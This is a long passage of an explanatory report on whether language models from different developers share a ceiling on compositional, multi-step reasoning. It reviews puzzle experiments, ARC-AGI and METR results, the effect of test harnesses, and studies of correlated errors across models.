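In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro fails at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers are long. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the only problem.

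In another test, two copies of Gemini took turns and discussed the puzzle. They did worse, with difficulties starting at four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

On River Crossing, however, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got results that contradicted the original study. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. That puzzle needs only a simple routine in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which take far fewer crossings but leave few safe choices. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two. The models Apple tested had failed with that boat size at three pairs, so not all the leading models of 2025 shared that failure.

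Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and had a software tool keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 used the tool to move one disk at a time, and it blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. Both models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions, and with eight disks they then repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

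The models in this test did not use their extended reasoning modes, and Su and colleagues ran each puzzle only once. The design may also have made the task harder. Each prompt contained the full history of moves, so once a model had gone wrong, its prompts included a growing record of its own bad moves. A memorised solution might have helped a model write the whole list at once, but it is less useful after a wrong move.

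The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the work differently and solved a far longer puzzle. It split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi among many separate calls to language models and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Under p^N, even a 50% chance of success requires an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves. No single model in the other studies came close to that rate, so the gain came from how the system organised the work. The length of chain that a system can complete therefore depends partly on the harness, and developers can extend it without changing the network.

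### Later models on the same puzzles

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on three of Apple's puzzles and six others. Their models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen Plus and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each puzzle came in five or six levels of difficulty. All the models failed eventually on most puzzles, but the model that got furthest varied:

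| Puzzle | Best models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | The only models not to fail completely at level 4 |
| Checker Jumping | GPT-5 Pro | Lasted longest, while several others failed from level 2 |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro | Stayed reliable, while the others often failed from level 2 |
| Logical satisfiability | GPT-5 Pro | Passed up to level 6, while most others failed from level 3 |
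| Water jugs | Gemini 3 Pro | The only model to solve level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | DeepSeek V3.2 | The only model to solve level 6 |

If the models shared a ceiling, they should fail at similar points, but they failed at different points on the same puzzle. No model was consistently ahead, either. GPT-5 Pro passed every level of the satisfiability puzzles, which involve finding true or false values that make a set of logical statements hold, but it failed at an earlier level of Tower of Hanoi than Gemini 3 Pro did.

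Two of the newer models kept solving Tower of Hanoi at higher difficulty levels than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is some evidence of progress. But the study reports results by difficulty level, so it has no 50% depth to compare with Apple's. The models also had to follow a strict output format, and Utsho and colleagues recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable solution within its budget. Some collapses may therefore have been failures to finish or format the answer.

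Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to fall gradually if models reasoned, and abruptly if they matched patterns. That test does not work for Tower of Hanoi because, as the table of success rates showed, a solver with the same small error rate on every move would also fail abruptly as disks were added.

There appear to be no published scores on Apple's puzzles for models released later in 2026.

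### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Tower of Hanoi doubles in length with every disk, which makes it a coarse measure of depth. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, increased the number of steps evenly instead, from 5 to 50 in fives. They tested five models 40 times at each depth in three domains, for 6,000 trials in all:

- In the grid domain, the model tracks nine numbers in a 3 × 3 grid through a series of rotations, swaps and shifts.
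- In the variables domain, seven variables hold different digits, and each step shifts the digits or changes one by simple arithmetic.
- In the alliances domain, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and each new one can imply others. For example, an ally of an ally is also an ally.

The researchers fitted p^N to each model's results. The table shows the per-step accuracy p that they found and, in brackets, the 50% depth that follows from it:

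| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (9.4) | 0.987 (53) | 0.863 (4.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (9.6) | 0.950 (13.5) | 0.736 (2.3) |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.924 (8.8) | 0.955 (15.1) | 0.684 (1.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (1.5) | 0.767 (2.6) | too low to measure |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 (1.9) | 0.634 (1.5) | too low to measure |

The three strongest models, from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, kept per-step accuracy above 0.92 in the first two domains. On the grid, that accuracy gives all three a 50% depth of only nine or ten steps. With variables, Claude's 50% depth was more than three times that of the other two, so the similar grid results aren't enough to conclude that the three developers had reached the same limit.

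The alliances domain looks most like a ceiling. The models failed 1,953 of 2,000 trials. The best 50% depth was Claude's, at about 4.7 steps, and even that is probably too high. The shortest problems tested had five steps, and Claude solved 35% of them, while the fitted formula predicts 48%. That result alone gives a 50% depth of about 3.3 steps. Claude's few correct answers on longer problems raised the fitted value, but more than half of its correct answers in this domain followed incorrect intermediate steps and were probably lucky.

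The formula fits loosely elsewhere too. On the grid, Claude scored 25% at ten steps, where the formula predicts 48%, and 10% at fifty, where the formula predicts 2.5%. With variables, DeepSeek scored 38% at five steps, where the formula predicts 79%. So the fitted values are useful for ranking models, but the scores at each number of steps are a better guide to where a model fails.

Chapra and colleagues suspect that the architecture causes the failure on alliances, though they do not claim to have proved it. A new alliance can change many of the 45 relationships among ten agents, and an error in one relationship spreads to others. They argue that attention has no good way to keep such nested relationships apart. But one "step" here can require many updates, so 4.7 steps may involve much more work than 4.7 steps on the grid.

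Claude failed all 20 alliance problems with 15 steps, whether or not it was told to restate every relationship after each step. Labelling a fixed slot for each agent raised its score to 20%. A change of format cannot alter the model's architecture, so at least part of the limit had another cause.

None of the five models was a reasoning model, which the researchers call their study's main limitation. In the alliances domain, Claude made its first error after about four steps on average. The researchers write that a model that went more than ten steps before its first error would seriously weaken the architectural explanation.

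Even with reasoning models included, a single round of tests could not show that a ceiling persists over time. The benchmark appeared in June 2026, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from early 2025, so their results don't show whether later models still fail at five steps or only at fifty. Every model scored low on alliances, so that domain is a good place to start testing successive releases.

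### Separating depth from other difficulties

Longer problems are often harder in other ways too, since they may offer more wrong turns or contain more irrelevant information. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) lets researchers separately vary the number of actions in the solution, how often the solver has to backtrack (for instance, to fetch something needed later), and how many distracting facts the problem contains. The models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of actions, which differed from model to model.

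*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) introduces DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems about finding routes through networks and planning proofs. It measures how far ahead a model must look before it can choose the right path, and how many branches there are. In one small network, point 5 connects to points 3 and 4, and only point 3 leads to point 6. A model going from 5 to 6 must look two links ahead to choose between the two branches.

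Reasoning models had done extremely well on an older set of network problems, but the researchers found that those problems were not very complex. On DeepRD, accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. A model can therefore score high on a benchmark of short problems and still fail on slightly longer ones. Failures can also be misread, because a model may fail from having to search among many branches rather than from the length of the chain.

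### Long chains with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues removed the need to search. In their running-total task, the prompt supplies both the numbers and the order to add them in, so the model only has to carry out the plan. They argue that many supposed failures of reasoning are failures of execution. In the Apple study, the models followed the correct solution for many moves before going wrong, so they probably knew what to do. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help.

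Models struggled even to carry out a plan. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got the first step right almost every time. But when the models received one word at a time, even the best, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones despite nearly the same first-step accuracy, so a single-step test would have missed most of the benefit of size.

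The models also became less accurate at later steps. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with their own version, in which they controlled the share of errors, and measured accuracy at step 100. If length alone caused the decline, the share of errors should not have affected that accuracy.

Smaller models were less accurate at step 100 than at earlier steps, even when every earlier answer in the record was correct. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were almost perfect with a correct record, but their accuracy fell as errors were added, which the researchers call self-conditioning. This probably happens because the models learned to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier mistakes make another more likely. Asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier answers from its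 input helped.

Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may have favored correct results over likely continuations. They also worked out each step without referring to their earlier answers. Developers had therefore already reduced the tendency of errors to lead to more errors by 2025, at least on this task.

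Sinha and colleagues then supplied all the words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried managed no more than six steps. DeepSeek V3 failed at four, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. The table gives the results for four leading reasoning models, with the error rates that p^N implies:

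| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied per-step accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2,176 | 99.99% | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 432 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 384 | 99.94% | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 120 | 99.81% | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 managed a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although their implied per-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. By the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy could keep up the steady doubling in task length that the AI evaluator METR has measured.

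If one Hanoi move were as hard as one addition, these figures would put Gemini 2.5 Pro below 50% between eight and nine disks, close to where the Spanish group saw it begin to fail. GPT-5 would still solve about 80% of puzzles with 11 disks. The two tasks are different, so the match for Gemini may be a coincidence. But each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so an 18-fold difference in length would look like a difference of only about four disks.

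The lengths may overstate how many dependent steps the models can carry out, because a model can do parts of this sum in parallel. Even so, a shared ceiling would not produce such a wide spread among four companies' models. Qwen3-Next, which mixes standard attention with a different kind of layer, also outperformed larger models that use only standard attention. Developers might therefore be able to lengthen the chain a model can follow by changing its architecture.

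## Scores across successive releases

If developers' models share a fixed ceiling, each new generation should fail on the same problems as the last, at about the same depth. Most of the experiments with puzzles and running totals tested each model once, and few researchers have repeated them on newer models. The best record of change comes from benchmarks that evaluators run on every new release. These measure composition less cleanly, because their tasks also require perception, exploration or programming. But they show whether newer models still fail in the ways that every developer's models once seemed to.

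The main example is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids next to their correct outputs, and the solver must work out the rules and apply them to a new input. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize announced that the second version would keep this format but be harder for AI while staying easy for people.

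Reasoning models had become good at puzzles with one overall rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, therefore uses puzzles in which several rules apply at once, one rule depends on the result of another, or the context determines which rule applies.

In one type of puzzle, the grid contains a colour key made up of small shapes that differ in colour and number of holes. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes in each larger shape, find the key shape with the same number, and paint the larger shape to match. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The colour lookup depends on the count, much as the second hop of a two-hop question depends on the first.

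Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concludes that people with no prior training can solve all of them. At launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models only a few percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. At high reasoning settings, o3 returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles and o4-mini to only 11, so ARC Prize warned against quoting their accuracy at those settings.

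The table shows how much each developer's scores have risen since then. The 2026 scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 2025 scores are those ARC Prize published when the models came out.

| Developer | 2025 | June and July 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 52.9% | GPT-5.6: 92.5% | GPT-6.2: 95.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% | Claude Fable 5: 89.2% | Claude Fable 5.2: 93.8% |
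| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.1% | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 60.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 94.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 16% | Grok 4.5: 52.6% | Grok 4.7: 61.4% |
| DeepSeek | – | V4 Flash: 61.4% | V4.1 Flash: 78.1% |
| Thinking Machines | – | Inkling: 36.5% | Inkling 2 Small: 81.7% |

Scores improved for all six developers, though not with every release. Grok 4.7, for example, scored about six points lower than Grok 4.6 had in August. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 was solving more than nine in ten puzzles, although the low scores of early 2025 could reasonably have been read as a shared inability to combine rules.

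These scores do not give a 50% depth, because the puzzles have no agreed number of steps, but the p^N formula allows a rough estimate of how much that depth changed. If every puzzle has the same number of steps, the 50% depth is proportional to 1 / ln(1/score). GPT-6.2, which scored 95.8%, would then have a 50% depth about 43 times that of Grok 4, which scored 16% in July 2025, whatever the number of steps. The true factor could be very different, since puzzles vary in length and a model may fail because it never recognises one of the rules.

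Some of the gain may also come from practice with the format. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, counts about 1,000 public training puzzles, and developers can generate many more. The public leaderboard uses a separate set of 120 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may already have encountered most of the kinds of rule used in that set, and would then only have to combine them.

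### Competition entries

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition, and news reports sometimes mix its results with those of general models. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, to qualify for a prize in 2026, entrants had to reach 85% on a private set of puzzles within a computing budget and publish their solutions. Their systems run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

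The best entry of 2025 scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, December 2025). ARC Prize released the 2026 results on December 4. Four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

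*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. It uses an open-source Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, shrunk to fit on four modest graphics processors. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents separately write programs to turn the input grids into the outputs, then test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answer. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together, not to any single component.

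Such systems suit one kind of puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of a general model, but they still help explain why models fail. The programs allow a combination of rules to be checked before answering, and an ordinary computer then applies those rules without slips. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's score a year earlier, although on a different set of puzzles. Gemini's low score therefore does not necessarily mean that its network was too small to combine the rules.

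### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the fixed puzzles with small games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win.

The score measures efficiency as well as success by comparing the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline, so a low score can mean that it failed levels or that it completed them using many more actions than people did. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

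Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the benchmark's creators saw this as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. ARC Prize later examined 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both models still scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they had the same patterns of error. These similarities are consistent with a ceiling shared by the two companies' models.

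By July, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Scores then rose quickly, though they depended heavily on the harness:

| Model | Listed | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 9 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 24 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
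| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but this is presumably the adapter score, as it is for the other models. With the adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state.

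Other developers remained far behind. In September and October, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. A shared ceiling cannot explain such a wide spread among models released within two months. It is harder to tell how much of the spread comes from compositional reasoning, because a model that explores badly never learns the rules it would have to combine.

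### The dispute over harnesses

In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness gave every model the same simple interface and discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with both settings enabled, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI argued that these settings match the way people use its models.

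The objection matters for any test of composition, because a model's written steps help only while they remain in its context. If the harness deletes them, the model has to work out the same results again. It may then score low because it lost intermediate results, even if it could have combined them.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways in September and said it would report both kinds of result from then on. Its provider adapter, like OpenAI's settings, preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long records. The results at different levels of reasoning effort were:

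| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the standard harness, the model may have needed the extra reasoning to reconstruct information it had lost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning off. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve then, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

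TNW also criticises the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which spread widely after the launch. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Both the model and the harness affected the scores. Astra scored far higher than Sol with the same harness, so the harness can't account for that difference. Astra also scored far higher with the adapter than without it, even though the network was the same, so that difference can't be due to a limit of the network.

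Zeng, Wang and colleagues found even larger effects from a harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% with the standard harness. ARC Prize has not verified this result. The researchers also reran the games that went badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. Their harness supplies a method for solving the games as well as a memory, so it does some of the work that the test was meant to leave to the model.

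Harnesses had also affected scores on the earlier tests. In November 2025 the company Poetiq announced very high scores on ARC-AGI-1 from software built around OpenAI's and Google's models. The system wrote code, ran it, fixed errors and combined several independent attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

The harness also affects how similar the developers look. With the standard harness, the best Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table have autumn scores ranging from 49.8% to 81.2%, and Anthropic leads. With adapters, they all score between 97.5% and 100%, and OpenAI leads. The standard scores suggest large differences in how well models choose what to write down. Someone who saw only the adapter scores would miss these differences and might conclude that the companies had converged.

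A higher score on one benchmark does not necessarily mean better reasoning in general. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, and did worse on long-context reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a limit on these games rose, but they are weaker evidence that models improved as much at composition elsewhere.

### METR's time horizons

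METR's measurements are closer to ordinary work. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

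Ord's half-life model assumes that an AI model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. Under that assumption, a model with a one-hour time horizon gets through any given hour with probability 50%, and a model with a 27-hour horizon does so with probability 0.5^(1/27), or about 97.5%. Going from one hour to 27 therefore cuts the failure rate per hour by a factor of 27. Like p^N, the half-life model is only a baseline.

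A 27-hour software task almost certainly contains long chains of dependent steps. A programmer cannot fix a fault before finding it, or build on a component that does not work yet. Models that could never follow more than ten or twenty such steps would be unlikely to finish half of these tasks. The results are therefore evidence against a low fixed ceiling on what models can do with written reasoning and tools.

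Scores based on how many hours tasks take people do not show how high a ceiling might be, because hours are a poor measure of depth. Converting 200 similar files can take a person all day, but it requires little depth because the conversions do not depend on one another. A task can also be slow for people because it requires knowledge that a model has already learned.

Software agents can also recover from mistakes by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. Under the earlier formula for repairs, an agent that often corrects its errors can stay accurate over any length of task, so it could have a very long time horizon without being especially accurate on each step. The horizon therefore combines per-step accuracy with the ability to notice errors, though the distinction hardly matters to a user.

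METR also measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. Only a large error in the human times could account for the whole 27-fold increase, but the exact rate of growth is less certain.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), whose results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

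The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they got at least one answer right in every family. But when a model had to answer a whole family correctly every time, the average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

How to interpret that drop depends on how many correct answers a family requires. The paper's abstract describes consistency over "repeated rollouts and closely related variants", which could mean four answers or sixteen. The scores rule out four. With four answers per family, each failed family would have at least one wrong answer in four, so a model that failed 19.5% of families would get at least 4.9% of answers wrong, for an accuracy of at most 95.1%. But every model in the top five reached 96%. The natural alternative is sixteen answers, from four attempts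 at each of the four questions.

If errors fell at random, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be p^16:

| Accuracy on one attempt | Four correct answers | Sixteen correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |

The models did much better than the last column predicts, so their errors must cluster in a few families, while they answer most families correctly every time. A model with 97% accuracy would give about 65 wrong answers out of 2,176. At the average rate of failure, those errors would fall in about 19 families, with three to four wrong answers out of sixteen in each, so the models are usually right even in the families where they fail.

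These figures measure reliability rather than composition. The sixteen answers do not depend on one another, so getting them all right does not require a chain of sixteen steps. Some individual questions require a short chain, like the one about the neon sign, where a model has to read a word, find its third letter and then identify the colour. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and more reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The models probably misread the picture more often than they failed to combine what they saw.

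The results still matter for compositional reasoning when the steps depend on images. If each step is a visual judgement with 97% accuracy, the chance of getting every step right (p^N) falls to 50% at about 23 steps. A model could therefore fail on long visual tasks even if it carried every result forward perfectly. Models from different developers might share this limit, but its cause would be their vision.

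The rate of complete families also ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among the 12 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models that the paper singles out, some of which are small and fast. There is only one round of results so far, so nobody can yet say whether the best scores will change.

### Why a new benchmark looks like a ceiling

Kelly and colleagues wrote seed questions, tried each one four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This filter was fairly loose, since a question that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of passing (1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46).

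Many benchmark designers select questions more strictly, with good reason, since a question that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. But this practice guarantees that every developer's models score low when a benchmark comes out.

Suppose three companies' models each answer 90% of a large pool of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. All three will fail the same question about one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a designer builds a benchmark only from the questions that all three fail, each model scores 0% on it. These questions have nothing in common except that the three models got them wrong, but the scores make it look as if they test something no model can do.

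The same selection can exaggerate later progress. A fourth model with the same 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would score 90% on this benchmark without being any better than the others. Selection should produce only one jump, with the first models that the designers had not used. On ARC-AGI-2, though, scores kept rising over several releases from the same companies.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, and the two older ones both tested video understanding. If models had long been unable to reason compositionally, one would expect some older reasoning benchmarks to be among those still below 80%, but there were none.

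Deveci and Ataman draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same pattern. They suspect that many gains are specific to one benchmark, perhaps because its questions were in the training data, and that scores drop whenever a new test appears. Their own data partly contradict this, since a model that improved on one benchmark usually improved on others of the same type. They also found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Someone who reads only the latest announcements will therefore see mostly tests that models have not yet solved, and may not realise how many they have solved.

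Scores near the top of a benchmark can stop rising even while models continue to improve. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and dated June to November 2026, have the same score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This may not reflect a shared ceiling on reasoning, because the test has only 100 puzzles and the one or two left unsolved may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer. Over the same months, Anthropic's best score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 89.2% to 93.8%.

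ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. If its designers succeed, the leading models will again start with similar low scores. Scores that stayed low through several generations of models, even with harnesses that let the models keep their intermediate results, would be the first sign of a real ceiling.

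## Whether different developers' models fail on the same questions

If models from different developers share a limit, they should tend to miss the same questions. Models can get similar scores while missing different questions, so several researchers have compared their answers question by question. They found that models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than would be expected by chance. But part of this overlap comes from wrong answer keys, faulty grading and answers cut short. In one study of 67 models, every mathematics question that all the models appeared to miss involved one of these problems.

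### Choosing the same wrong answer

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using answers recorded by two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

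More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. Sharing a company or an architecture mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, adding about 7 and 8 points respectively, but accuracy still had an independent effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging in their answers even when they look different on the surface.

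Some models from different developers may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The two also have the same accuracy, 77.99%, in Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the data, *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*. A match this close looks more like one model under two names, or a mix-up in the records, than two companies independently reaching the same limit.

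Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common way to correct for this is to calculate

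similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A similarity of zero means they agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each option.

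Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy on both tests. They also found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make models more diverse. This suggests that shared training data or methods may matter more than shared architecture, although their analysis of causes was preliminary.

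For a shared ceiling, how often models are wrong on the same question matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer, so neither measure is quite suited to testing for one. If two models lose track of a long running total at different points, they fail the same question because it is too long for both of them, but their wrong totals will differ, and Kim and colleagues' measure would record no agreement. Conversely, two models that rarely fail the same question can still give the same wrong answer whenever they both fail.

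### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

Chance is also a weak standard of comparison, because wrong options are rarely equally attractive. If three quarters of the models that miss a question choose one tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two such models will agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. Kim and colleagues found an average of 60% on HELM, so tempting options alone could explain that average, although the models may find those options tempting because they share a misconception.

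Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, and allowed for this when measuring how many wrong answers the pair shared. The pairs that still shared more wrong answers tended to be those whose replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts had a similar structure, as judged by how well a compression program could shorten the two replies together. The correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was modest, averaging about −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

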